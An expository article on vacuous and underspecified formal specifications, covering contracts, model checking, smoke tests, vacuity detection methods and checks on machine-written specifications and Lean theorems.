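# Vacuous and underspecified formal specifications, and how to detect them

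## What a specification excludes, and how it can exclude too little

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as its designers require. The designers write a formal specification, a statement in a logical language that the system either satisfies or does not, and a software tool checks a proof that the system satisfies it. Engineers have made the effort to verify operating-system kernels and distributed systems because a proof covers every input that the specification covers, while testing tries only some of a program's inputs.

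A proof shows only that the system satisfies its specification. If the specification is trivially true, or omits the condition that people cared about, the proof still succeeds, usually with less effort. Anyone who receives a specification with a successful proof therefore still needs to judge whether the specification excludes enough.

### Contracts, state models and proofs

For a single program, the specification is usually a contract. Its precondition states what the program may assume about its input, and its postcondition states what the program must guarantee about its output. The claim that program C meets the contract with precondition P and postcondition Q is written {P} C {Q} and called a Hoare triple. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contracts written by language models, defines this to mean that for every input that satisfies P and on which C terminates,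 the output satisfies Q. Under this definition, called partial correctness, a program that loops forever satisfies every contract because it produces no output. Total correctness also requires the program to terminate. Some verifiers let the user choose between the two, including the one that *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) builds on.

Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, the programmer writes the contract beside the code in `requires` and `ensures` clauses and adds hints, such as loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop). The verifier translates all of this into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves every formula, the verifier accepts the file, and this counts as the proof.

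Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. Its precondition guarantees that the list has at least one element and contains only whole numbers of 0 or more, but the result may be any whole number, even a negative one. We can write three postconditions for this program, each stronger than the last.

| Contract | Postcondition | Results it admits for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | A wrong program that satisfies it |
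|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | result ≥ 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | always return 0 |
| Upper-bound | result ≥ every element | 5, 6, 7 and so on | return the sum of the list |
| Exact | result ≥ every element, and result is in the list | 5 | none that terminates |

A correct program satisfies all three, so a verifier can accept it against any of them. But a verifier can also accept incorrect programs. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) use a contract of the non-negative kind, and the verifier accepts a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the upper-bound contract allows a program to return 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], even though this contract looks much stricter. They fix this by also requiring the result to be in the list. The precondition is needed too, because without it the exact contract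 would apply to the empty list, which has no element to return, and no terminating program could satisfy it.

Contracts suit programs that take an input and return an output. A lift controller or a communication protocol runs indefinitely, so engineers describe it with a state model, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, the states that can follow it. A run of the model is an endless sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it. Model checking automatically explores all the model's states to decide whether a formula about its behaviour over time holds.

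A model with three states is enough to show how this works. The system starts in *idle*, from which it may stay idle or move to *requesting*. From *requesting* it always moves to *acknowledging*, and from *acknowledging* it always returns to *idle*. The proposition `request` is true in the requesting state only, and `ack` is true in the acknowledging state only. The people who built the system want an acknowledgement one step after every request, and they write

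AG(request → AX ack)

A means "on all runs", G "at every moment" and X "at the next step". The formula therefore means that in every reachable state, if there is a request, every possible next state has an acknowledgement. The model checker finds one state with a request, determines that its only successor is the acknowledging state, and reports that the rule holds.

Temporal formulas also use "until". The formula "p until q" holds on a run when q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before that. From the requesting state, "request until ack" holds because the request is true now and the acknowledgement is true at the next step. If q is already true at the first step, the formula holds whether or not p is ever true. This is one way part of a formula can have no effect on the result without anyone noticing.

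When a rule fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the rule, for an engineer to study. When the rule holds, most model checkers return nothing further. Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, describes a growing awareness among researchers that a successful check is also a reason to suspect an error in the model or the specification.

### The set of behaviours a specification admits

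The cleanest way to compare specifications is to ask which behaviours each one lets through. For a program, a behaviour is a pair (x, y) of an input and an output. A contract admits the pair when "if Pre(x) then Post(x, y)" is true. In logic an if-then statement is true whenever its if-part is false, so for an input outside the precondition a contract admits every output whatever. For a state model, a behaviour is a run, and the rule about requests admits exactly those runs on which each request meets an acknowledgement one step later. (Some temporal formulas concern the branching of possible futures and do not reduce to a set of runs. This one does.)

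Verifying a system then means showing that all its behaviours are in the set that the specification admits. The intent, which is what the people concerned want the system to do, also defines a set of behaviours. A specification is too weak, or underspecified, if it admits a behaviour that the intent excludes, and too strong if it rejects a behaviour that the intent allows. A specification can be both. For example, if lists may contain negative numbers, the non-negative contract still admits 0 for [5, 3, 7] but rejects −3, the right answer for [−3, −7].

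An engineer usually notices a specification that is too strong, because a correct program fails to verify against it. A specification that is too weak causes no such failure, since enlarging the admitted set makes the inclusion easier to prove. A high rate of successful proofs may therefore be a symptom of weak specifications, and Wang and colleagues warn that a workflow can look better than its rivals only because it emits looser contracts. Weak specifications also affect calling code, which verifiers check against the contract of the function it calls, not its body. Huang and colleagues observe that a caller relying on the upper-bound contract cannot prove anything that depends on the maximum being an element of the list, even if the function is correct.

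A stricter postcondition makes a contract stronger, but a stricter precondition makes it weaker, because the contract doesn't constrain what the program does on inputs that the precondition excludes. For example, if a search routine's precondition requires a strictly increasing array, the routine can return anything on an array with a repeated value and still meet its contract. If the precondition doesn't require sorted input, the contract is too strong for binary search, which is correct only on sorted arrays.

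A specification that accepts several outputs for one input is too weak only if the task was meant to exclude some of them. If a function returns the elements common to two lists and their order doesn't matter, its contract should accept both [4, 5] and [5, 4]. Feng and colleagues found that their specification generator sometimes added a tie-breaking rule that the task didn't mention, so those specifications rejected legitimate answers.

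### Four ways to exclude too little

A specification can be true of everything. The postcondition `ensures true` is the simplest example, and an always-false precondition has the same effect, since any program then satisfies the contract. Less obvious cases are easy to write. If the programmer declares the result of the maximum program as a natural number, then "result ≥ 0" excludes nothing, because the type already rules out negative values. The same goes for temporal rules. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, a theoretical paper on checking specifications before any system exists, calls a specification inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to a simpler mutated version of itself. The paper shows that a specification is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. This failure can therefore be found by examining the formula alone.

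In a second kind of failure, the formula is sensible and other systems could violate it, but *its trigger never arises* in the system at hand. If the three-state model loses its arrow from idle to requesting, the rule AG(request → AX ack) still holds, and would hold with anything in place of `ack`. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give nearly the same example, a rule that an acknowledgement must eventually follow every request, in a system where the environment controls the requests and never makes one. They credit Beatty and Bryant (1994) with the original name, "antecedent failure". The formula may be exactly what the engineers meant, and the mistake may be in the model, such as an overly restrictive assumption about the environment. Tools treat the two failures separately. *Rule Sanity Checks*, in the manual for Certora's commercial verifier, lists one check for rules that pass because they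 rule out every case and another for assertions that are tautologies.

Some specifications accept a system that does nothing. With the missing arrow restored, the three-state system makes requests and acknowledges them, so the trigger does arise, but the rule would also accept a replacement that stays in idle forever. A safety property, in the logician's sense, states that something bad never happens, so a system that does nothing satisfies it unless inactivity can cause the bad event. For example, "The cash machine never pays out before someone enters a PIN" is true of a cash machine with no power. Whether this is a defect depends on the intent, and engineers often accept it and write a separate requirement that something good eventually happens.

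A specification can be so weak that a program satisfies it without doing the intended task. In a task from Feng and colleagues, a function must return true if an array is a rotated copy of a sorted one and false otherwise. A draft postcondition contained only "if the result is true, then the array is sorted and rotated", so a program that always returns false satisfies it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a contract for finding the elements that two lists share, which GPT-4 wrote and expert reviewers had labelled strong. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. The repair in each case was to replace "if" with "if and only if".

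The hardest failure to see is a specification that excludes some wrong outputs but still *admits a specific bad behaviour*. The upper-bound contract is one example. It rules out 0 and 4 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and every part of it has an effect, but a program that returns the sum satisfies it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a function should return a shortest list from a collection. The contract specifies the correct length but does not require the result to belong to the collection, so it admits [9] for the collection containing [1, 2] and [3]. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test bed where AI agents write contracts for competition programming problems, illustrates the failure with binary search. The task is to find the leftmost position of a value. A contract that requires only that the value be at the returned position admits position 3 for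 the value 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], although the answer is 1, counting from 0.

The request rule has similar gaps. A device that keeps its acknowledgement signal on permanently satisfies it, and so does one that sends acknowledgements nobody asked for. Neither the formula nor the model marks these behaviours as bad, so someone has to know that an acknowledgement is supposed to carry information.

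### "Sound" and "complete" in opposite senses

Researchers use the words "sound" and "complete" to describe the two directions of error, but they disagree about which word applies to which direction.

| Work | An "unsound" postcondition | An "incomplete" postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | rejects a right output (too strong) | admits a wrong output (too weak) |
| Lahiri | rejects a right output (too strong) | admits a wrong output (too weak) |
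| Huang and colleagues | rejects an output the program produces | admits an output the program cannot produce |
| Agarwal and colleagues | admits a wrong output (too weak) | rejects a right output (too strong) |
| Wang and colleagues | admits an output that a trusted contract excludes | rejects an output that the trusted contract allows |

Each usage of "sound" follows from a different view of what a specification is. A specification seen as a description of correct behaviour is sound if it is true of all correct behaviour, while one seen as a filter that certifies outputs is sound if it rejects every incorrect output. *Spec-Harness* (2026), a method for assessing specifications that language models write, uses "correct" and "complete" instead. Under its definitions, `ensures true` gets a perfect score for correctness and zero for completeness.

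Agarwal and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues about postconditions but not about preconditions. For example, the search routine discussed earlier has a precondition that wrongly requires a strictly increasing array. Agarwal and colleagues treat a precondition as a test for valid inputs, so they call this one incomplete because it rejects some valid inputs. Wang and colleagues treat the whole contract as a guarantee, which is weaker when it covers fewer inputs, so they call the contract unsound. The terms "too weak" and "too strong", defined by the set of behaviours a specification admits, avoid this problem.

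The table does not show another, more consequential difference. Huang and colleagues measure a specification against the program, and they state that this does not recover intent that is missing from the code. If the maximum program had a bug and returned the sum of the list, the contract "result = sum of the elements" would be sound and complete in their sense, even though it describes the buggy behavior.

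### Why no tool can prove a specification right

A proof relates a program to a specification, both of which are formal. The intent behind them is informal, and may exist only as a paragraph of English or an expectation nobody wrote down. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, concludes that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user meant. His later paper adds that the user is the only authority on whether it does.

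The request "remove duplicates from this list" is ambiguous. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. Each reading has a precise contract and a program that provably satisfies it, so a proof cannot determine which one the speaker meant. Writing the intent down formally produces another specification, which is open to the same doubt. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with language models, argues that formal verification leaves underspecification in place and shifts the burden of precision onto the specification.

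A tool can compare the specification with a reference that somebody has reason to trust as a stand-in for the intent. The reference may be a contract written by an expert, in which case the comparison covers all inputs but inherits any mistakes the expert made. It may also be a list of right and wrong outputs, which samples only a few behaviours and can itself be wrong. In one set of tests that Lahiri examined, a copying error had changed the cube of 5 from 125 to 25. If no trusted reference exists, the tool can compare the specification with a second draft. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has a model formalise the same request separately in two languages with incompatible structures, and accepts the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This method depends on the two drafts not misreading the request in the same way.

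Even the checks that seem to need no reference make a small assumption about intent. A tool can prove that a postcondition is always true, or that the second half of a rule never matters in a given model, but calling either a defect assumes that nobody writes a clause intending it to have no effect. Because that assumption holds for almost any specification, the checks can be applied without knowing what the system is for. Without that knowledge, however, they cannot distinguish the upper-bound contract from the exact one.

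## Checking that the assumptions can be met at all

Of the checks that need no knowledge of a system's purpose, the cheapest is to find out whether any input can meet the specification's assumptions. Suppose a function takes a whole number x, and its contract contains these two lines:

```
requires x > 5
requires x < 3
```

No number satisfies both conditions. Perhaps someone required both where they meant "either one". If we add the postcondition `result == 42` and a body that returns x, the verifier accepts the function, as it accepts any function whose precondition is always false.

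Any other postcondition would pass too. To prove that a goal follows from some assumptions, the verifier uses its solver to look for values that make the assumptions true and the goal false. If the solver shows that there are none, it returns "unsatisfiable", and the verifier accepts the goal. With the two lines above, no values make the assumptions true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for `result == 42`, `result != 42` and every other goal.

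### Asking the verifier to prove "false"

A verifier can prove `false` only from assumptions that contradict each other. To check for a contradiction, an engineer can write `assert false` as the first line of the function's body and run the verifier. If the verifier accepts the line, the assumptions are contradictory. The engineer then has to delete the line, because verifiers assume each assertion holds in the code after it.

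If the verifier rejects the line, the assumptions may still be contradictory. The verifier rejects it whenever the solver returns "satisfiable" or "unknown" rather than "unsatisfiable", and "unknown" means that the solver stopped without an answer or ran out of time. Solvers often return "unknown" when the assumptions contain "for all" or multiply variables together, since no algorithm can decide every formula of that kind. Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, who build the check into the C verifier Frama-C/WP, therefore call it a test, not a proof.

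We can show that assumptions can be met by finding a concrete input that meets them. For example, if a contract's only assumption is `x > 5`, substituting 6 for `x` is enough. When an assumption enters partway through a program, such as after a call to another function, we need a whole run that reaches that point. A single input can't confirm a general assumption, such as an axiom about all lists, because it tests only one case.

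### Where contradictions come from

Verifiers catch some contradictory preconditions without any extra check. When one function calls another, the verifier must prove the called function's precondition, which it can't do if no input satisfies that precondition. *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't cover functions that nothing else in the program calls.

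Functions with a contract but no body are a more dangerous source of contradictory assumptions, because the verifier assumes their postconditions and has no code to check them against. In an example from Dafny (2023), a search routine `Find` takes a start and an end index and promises a result strictly between them. A caller passes 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them, so the verifier accepts any assertion after the call, including a false one about which element the search found. The contradiction arises only when the indices are equal or adjacent, so testing the contract with indices further apart would not reveal it.

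Blanchard and colleagues give a similar case in C. The contract of an external function `incr` states both that the function changes no memory and that the number its argument points to has gone up by one. As a result, a caller that starts at 0, increments once and returns the number verifies against the postcondition "the result is 42". Under partial correctness, a loop that never ends, such as `while (x > 0)` with a positive x and an empty body, also lets false claims about the code after it verify.

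### What the tools report

Frama-C/WP runs the check with the option `-wp-smoke-tests`. The tool tries to prove `false` at the start of each function and loop, and at points where a branch or call could have made the code unreachable. If a proof succeeds, Frama-C reports a failed smoke test and its line. Some of these alarms are harmless. For example, a programmer may guard against division by zero even though the precondition rules out zero, so the branch that handles zero is unreachable. Writing `assert \false` in that branch records that this is intended and silences the alarm.

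Blanchard and colleagues ran the tests on a JavaCard virtual machine, the software that runs programs on smart cards, with over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C generated 2,350 tests, of which 37 failed, all harmlessly. The tests added about 20 minutes to a proof run of over four hours. With a time limit of one second per test instead of the usual two, the tool missed five of the 37 failures. Limits of three, five and ten seconds found no failures beyond the 37. These results support a two-second limit for that project, but every run would have missed a contradiction that takes the solver a minute to find.

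Dafny can detect contradictory assumptions from the proof it already does. With `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, it labels each assumption and the goal before sending them to the solver. When the solver returns "unsatisfiable", it also returns a list of the labelled parts it used. If the goal isn't on the list, the assumptions alone are contradictory, and Dafny prints the warning "proved using contradictory assumptions". The solver doesn't guarantee that its list is the shortest possible. If the list includes the goal unnecessarily, Dafny gives no warning.

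Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, measured this on four Dafny projects at Amazon. Total verification time rose by 20% to 73%, mostly because of a few hard proofs, while the median proof took about as long as before. Failed proofs also rose, from 6 to 28 among roughly 22,800 goals, since labelling changes the solver's task and can make a fragile proof fail. Of the 168 warnings that they class as contradictory assumptions, 31 came from deliberate proofs by contradiction and 17 from places where a programmer had written `assume false` to skip a difficult proof. Another 69 came from a contradiction in the axioms that Dafny adds to every program, which its developers have since fixed. On the one project where they could compare the two methods, an older smoke-test feature took about 30% longer than the new method and produced 2,897 warnings, compared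 with 78 of all kinds from the new method.

The Certora Prover checks rules about smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A rule lists requirements, calls some of the contract's functions and then makes assertions. According to Certora's *Vacuity* tutorial, the tool by default marks a rule with contradictory requirements as verified, even if its only assertion is `false`. The option `--rule_sanity basic` also checks whether any run can reach the end of the rule when the tool ignores the assertions.

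The reachability test also finds contradictions between lines. One Certora rule uses the same transaction details for a deposit and a transfer. The deposit fails unless the transaction carries a payment, and the transfer fails if it does, so no run gets past both calls. The test would miss an assertion of the form "if p then q" where p is never true, because the run still reaches the end of the rule. The corresponding problem in temporal formulas is called antecedent failure. Certora's `advanced` setting reports assertions where p is never true, but the company recommends starting with `basic` because some of the rules that `advanced` flags are correct.

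Certora's *Built-in Rules* include a separate test for functions that fail on every input. Any rule that calls such a function would be vacuous. The most likely cause of such a failure is that the tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. So the verifier's settings can cause a contradiction even when the specification has no mistake.

Kani, a model checker for Rust programs, can search for a run that reaches a given line with a given condition true. The user writes a small test function, or harness, in which some values can be anything, and adds `kani::cover!(condition)` at that line. Kani's *Cover statement* design document explains that the tool then tries to prove two assertions there, `false` and the negation of the condition. If it proves `false`, no run reaches the line, and the result is UNREACHABLE. If it proves only the negation, the line can be reached but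 the condition is never true there, and the result is UNSATISFIABLE. If both assertions fail, Kani has found a run and reports SATISFIED, and the user can extract the input values as a unit test.

A cover statement tests only the condition the user thought to write, and by default a negative result doesn't affect the verdict. Kani's *Verification results* page shows "0 of 1 cover properties satisfied" directly above "SUCCESSFUL", so anyone who reads only the last line will miss the negative result. The design document describes an option, `--fail-uncoverable`, that turns such a result into a failure.

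GNATprove, a verifier for the SPARK subset of Ada, has similar warnings for preconditions, postconditions and assumptions that are always false, as AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* describes. These checks need no human judgement to run, so they also suit automatic pipelines. In *KaPilot* (2026), a language model writes Kani contracts for Rust code. A contract with `requires(false)` passes verification, so the system uses Kani's reachability results to detect such contracts and sends them back to the model for repair.

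### Filtering machine-written theorems

In a proof assistant such as Lean, contradictory hypotheses make every conclusion provable. Language models that translate mathematical problems into Lean sometimes write such hypotheses. For *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) translated problems from a collection of 869,659 to make training data. One resulting theorem, about an angle, included the hypothesis that z² = −1 for every complex number z. This is false for z = 1, so the theorem was provable but useless.

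Their filter replaced each theorem's conclusion with `False`, had their prover model attempt a proof, and discarded the theorem if the model succeeded. This filter and a second one, in which the model graded the theorems for quality, left 712,073 theorems. They give no separate count for the contradiction test, and they estimate that at least 20% of the remaining theorems were still incorrect. A theorem with contradictory assumptions also stays in the data if the model can't prove the contradiction.

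To deal with the incorrect theorems, Xin and colleagues searched in parallel for a proof of each conclusion and a proof of its negation, stopping when they found either. This can't replace the contradiction test, because if the hypotheses are contradictory, both proofs exist, and whichever the search finds first will look like a genuine result.

*FaithformBench* (2026), which measures how faithfully models translate mathematical reasoning, gives a prover the whole statement and its negation, then sorts the results into proved, refuted and inconclusive. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true as a whole, so it can come out as proved or inconclusive but never as refuted. Without a separate check, a vacuous theorem can be counted as a success.

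In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) run their check after the proof is finished. They replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and test whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. This applies the idea behind Dafny's warnings to Lean proofs. The check needs one more compilation rather than a new proof search, but it misses contradictory hypotheses when the proof doesn't use the contradiction.

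They added it because of a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. A language model had translated the Lean version back into English, and a second model had judged the translation faithful to the source. Only a review of the proof showed that two hypotheses, one about whether the list of zeros was complete and one about its order, could not both hold. Comparing a translation with the source is a poor way to find this kind of error, since each hypothesis can look right by itself.

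Mei and Douglas combine the contradiction check with language-model judges and numerical tests. On 471 statements about special functions, some with deliberate errors, 4.8% of the statements the combination accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for a single GPT-5.5 judge. But the combination flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for the single judge. These figures are for all the checks together, so they don't isolate the contribution of the contradiction check.

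### Consistent assumptions that still exclude too much

Assumptions can be consistent and still leave out inputs that occur in practice. Kani (2023) demonstrates this with a function that should return an array in which the last element of every slice (a run of neighbouring elements) is at least the sum of the elements before it. The harness picks random start and end indices for a slice of a five-element array and requires the end index to be less than 5. Rust slices exclude the element at the end index, so the harness never tests a slice that contains the array's last element. Verification succeeds even for [5, 8, 20, 57, 70], which breaks the rule because 20 + 57 is more than 70.

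A proof of `false` fails here, as it should, because many slices meet the assumptions. A cover statement checking whether a slice could span the whole array exposed the error. The first repair included the element at the end index, but a second cover statement revealed that this made empty slices impossible. Whoever wrote these statements had thought about which cases matter. For a list, those might be the empty list, a single element, repeated values and the maximum length.

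An assumption can be logically consistent and still never hold in the actual data. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 clauses that restrict who may do what in a computer system. Each clause was tested to confirm that it blocked no request the system should grant. Twelve passed only because they applied to no request. One restricted "Registered Private Receivers" of documents, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. The phrase isn't contradictory, so a solver without the list of receivers would not detect the problem. The remedy was to require each clause to cover at least one actual request, which took no extra work because the first test already went through all the requests.

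The verifier assumes axioms everywhere without proof. If an axiom states that a constant is at least 0 and a precondition requires it to be negative, a smoke test finds the contradiction. Blanchard and colleagues used smoke tests to find contradictions in Frama-C/WP's own logic library, and its developers have since replaced most of the axioms with statements that they prove. But an axiom can be false without contradicting anything. If we wrongly assume that an external routine returns a sorted list, trying to prove `false` from the specification won't expose the mistake, so someone has to test or verify the routine itself.

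Testing the assumptions also doesn't reveal whether the postcondition rules anything out. The contract `ensures true` with no precondition has consistent assumptions but allows any result, and Vempaty and colleagues found machine-written programs that had passed verification with contracts that barely constrained the result. One can check for this by trying to prove the postcondition without the assumptions. Certora does so in its `advanced` setting and flags assertions such as "x < 2 or x ≥ 2". Because it takes into account the code of the functions that the rule calls, it would also flag the assertion that a squaring function never returns a negative number. The engineer may have wanted to confirm exactly that, so a person has to decide whether the warning points to a mistake.

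## Detecting vacuous passes in model checking

A temporal rule can pass for a trivial reason even when its assumptions are consistent. For example, a rule of the form AG(p → q) passes if p is false in every reachable state. This happens in the three-state request model without its arrow from *idle* to *requesting*. Beatty and Bryant (1994) named this problem antecedent failure in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*.

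An engineer can expose the problem with one extra run of the model checker, checking AG ¬request, which means that no reachable state has a request. If that formula holds too, the original rule never applied. For years engineers wrote such formulas by hand, for whichever triggers they thought of. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) still described this "rather unsystematic approach" as the usual one in industry. The method also works only for rules with an obvious trigger, and many temporal formulas have several implications or none.

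### Parts that make no difference

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, proposed an automatic method for detecting vacuous passes in 1997 and published a fuller version in 2001. They asked whether any part of the formula, trigger or not, has no effect on the result. The parts of AG(request → AX ack) are `request`, `ack`, `AX ack` and `request → AX ack`.

Write φ for the formula, ψ for one of its parts, M for the model, and φ[ψ ← ψ′] for the formula that results from putting ψ′ in place of ψ. Then:

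- ψ *does not affect* φ in M if, for every formula ψ′, M satisfies φ[ψ ← ψ′] exactly when M satisfies φ.
- φ passes *vacuously* in M if M satisfies φ and some part of φ does not affect it.

A model checker can't apply the first definition directly, because there are infinitely many formulas to try as ψ′. Instead, it can try only the replacement that is hardest for the model to satisfy, which depends on the part's polarity. A part has positive polarity if it lies under an even number of negations (zero counts as even), and negative polarity if it lies under an odd number. The left side of an implication counts as negated, because p → q means "not p, or q". In the request rule, `ack` is therefore positive and `request` is negative.

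If a formula holds in the model and a part occurs in it only once, one replacement is enough to check whether that part affects the formula. The check replaces a positive part with `false` and a negative part with `true`. The part does not affect the formula exactly when the new formula also holds.

To see why, suppose that x implies y at every step. If ψ is positive in φ, then φ[ψ ← x] implies φ[ψ ← y]. We can check this by building φ up from ψ one operator at a time. "And", "or", "next", "always" and "until" all preserve the implication. For example, if "x until q" holds on a run, x is true at every step before q becomes true, so y is too, and "y until q" also holds. A negation reverses the implication, because ¬y implies ¬x, and a second negation restores it.

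Since `false` implies every formula, if the model satisfies φ[ψ ← false], it also satisfies φ[ψ ← ψ′] for every ψ′, so ψ does not affect φ. Conversely, if ψ does not affect φ, the model must satisfy φ[ψ ← false], since `false` is one of the possible replacements. For a negative part, the same argument works with `true`, which every formula implies.

To find out whether any part makes no difference, the method only has to test the smallest parts, which are usually the individual propositions. If `AX ack` makes no difference, then neither does `ack`, because any change to `ack` is also a change to `AX ack`. A formula with n smallest parts needs n runs of the model checker, plus the initial run that showed the formula holds. The request rule needs three runs in all.

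### The request rule, worked through

The rule holds in the original model. Replacing `ack` by `false` gives AG(request → AX false). Every state has a successor, so `AX false` is never true, and the new formula reduces to AG ¬request, the formula engineers used to write by hand. It fails because the device can reach the requesting state. Replacing `request` by `true` gives AG AX ack, which requires an acknowledgement at every step after the first. This fails too, because the device can stay idle. Both subformulas affect the result, so the pass is not vacuous.

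The same two replacements give different results when we change the model. In every row of this table, the original rule holds.

| Model | `ack` replaced by `false` | `request` replaced by `true` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | fails | not vacuous |
| No arrow from idle to requesting | holds | fails | vacuous: `ack` makes no difference |
| Acknowledgement signal always on | fails | holds | vacuous: `request` makes no difference |
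| Extra arrow from idle to acknowledging | fails | fails | not vacuous |

The second row shows antecedent failure. A search for missing triggers would not find the problem in the third row, because requests do occur there and each one is acknowledged. That device would pass the rule no matter how its requests behaved, which may mean that the acknowledgement signal is stuck.

In the last row, the device sometimes sends an acknowledgement that nobody requested, but the method raises no alarm. Every part of the rule affects the result, yet the rule is still too weak. Changing the system, as coverage measures do, can expose this weakness, but changing the formula can't.

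The check has a more serious gap for rules with a single proposition. In AG ¬bad, where `bad` stands for an event that must never happen, replacing `bad` by `true` gives AG false, which fails in every model. The check therefore never flags a rule of this form, even if the system does nothing or a mistake in the definition of `bad` makes it false everywhere. Writing out the definition gives the check more subformulas to replace. If `bad` means that a door is open while a machine is running, the rule becomes AG ¬(open ∧ running). Replacing `running` by `true` gives AG ¬open, and if that holds, the engineer learns that the door never opens in the model.

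### A trigger that occurs with nothing left to check

Suppose the device also has a signal `busy`, which should stay on from the step after a request until the acknowledgement arrives:

AG(request → AX A[busy U ack])

U stands for "until". In the three-state model, the acknowledgement arrives one step after the request, so the until-formula is true at once and the model checker never has to evaluate `busy`. The rule passes even if the device has no working busy signal.

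A test for antecedent failure would find nothing wrong, because requests occur. The general method replaces `busy`, which occurs positively, with `false`. "False until ack" can hold only if `ack` is already true, so the new formula is equivalent to AG(request → AX ack), which holds. Therefore `busy` makes no difference to the result.

If we add a state *waiting* between requesting and acknowledging, with `busy` true in it, the original rule still holds but the replacement fails. It fails because the device is in the waiting state one step after a request, and there is no acknowledgement yet.

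Whether the first result is a defect depends on the device. The model may leave out a delay that the hardware has, in which case nobody has verified the busy signal. Or the device may answer in one step, and the engineer copied the rule from a slower version. The model checker can't determine which case applies.

### Reading a witness

When a replacement formula fails, the model checker returns a counterexample. For rules that must hold on all runs, this counterexample also illustrates how the original rule can hold non-vacuously. The run satisfies the original, as all runs do, but violates the version with ψ replaced, so ψ must affect whether the rule holds on that run. Such a run is called a witness, and finding it requires no further check.

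Replacing `ack` with `false` in the original model yields the witness *idle, requesting, acknowledging*, which an engineer can read as an example of behaviour that satisfies the rule. The other replacement yields *idle, idle*, which shows only that the device need not acknowledge anything when there is no request. The useful witnesses usually come from replacing the part of a rule that states what must happen.

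A witness can reveal faults that no formula covers. In the model with a waiting state, the witness for `busy` runs through *idle, requesting, waiting, acknowledging*. Someone who knows the protocol may notice that the request signal drops while the device is waiting, although the other side is supposed to hold it, or that the acknowledgement comes sooner than the hardware allows. The rule is true in both cases, and the reader finds the fault by comparing the run with what they expected.

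Beer and colleagues found it worthwhile to read the witnesses, which exposed a problem in about 10% of the formulas that passed non-vacuously. But a witness is one run, and the model checker picks it to show that a part of the formula matters, whether or not the run is typical. In the model with the extra arrow, both witnesses can be the same as before, and neither contains an unrequested acknowledgement.

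### Parts that occur more than once

The IBM method covered only a limited class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended it in 1999, with a journal version in 2003, to CTL*, a logic that includes both linear formulas, which describe single runs of a system, and branching formulas, which describe the tree of possible futures. Their method flags any single occurrence of a subformula that doesn't affect the result, using one model-checking run per occurrence. It still requires every occurrence to have a definite polarity.

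This fails for some ordinary formulas. Engineers commonly pair a rule with a requirement that its trigger eventually happens. *Regular Vacuity* (Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues, 2005) gives the example "always (ψ → θ), and eventually ψ", where ψ is negative in the first half and positive in the second. Languages for specifying hardware also have operators, such as exclusive or, in which even a single occurrence of a subformula has no definite polarity. Written out in full, "exactly one of p and q is true" contains p once without a negation and once with one.

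Suppose a tool checks for vacuity by replacing a repeated part of a formula with `true` everywhere, then with `false` everywhere, ignoring polarity. The rule "once the alarm is on, it stays on" is AG(alarm → AX alarm), and replacing `alarm` with either value makes the formula always true. The tool would therefore flag the rule in every system that satisfies it, even one where the alarm starts off, comes on and then stays on.

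Testing each occurrence separately can miss an obviously vacuous pass. The formula AG(alarm → alarm) holds in every system. Replacing the first `alarm` with `true` gives "the alarm is always on", and replacing the second with `false` gives "the alarm is never on". Both fail in a system whose alarm is sometimes on and sometimes off, so the method reports that each occurrence matters.

To deal with this, Armoni and colleagues proposed a definition for linear formulas called trace vacuity. They replace every occurrence of the part being tested with a new proposition x, which can be true or false at each step of a run, independently of everything else in the model. The part has no effect if the resulting formula holds on every run for every choice of values for x. For AG(alarm → alarm), the replacement gives AG(x → x), which always holds, so the check flags the original formula. For the rule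 that the alarm stays on once it is on, x can be true at one step and false at the next, so the resulting formula fails, which shows that `alarm` matters.

The test is easy to implement. The tool makes two copies of each state, one with x true and one with x false, and lets the system move from either copy to both copies of each successor. It then runs the model checker once on the altered formula. Many model checkers represent sets of states by formulas over variables, and for these the change adds one variable. The worst-case time is still proportional to the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula, as in ordinary model checking of linear formulas.

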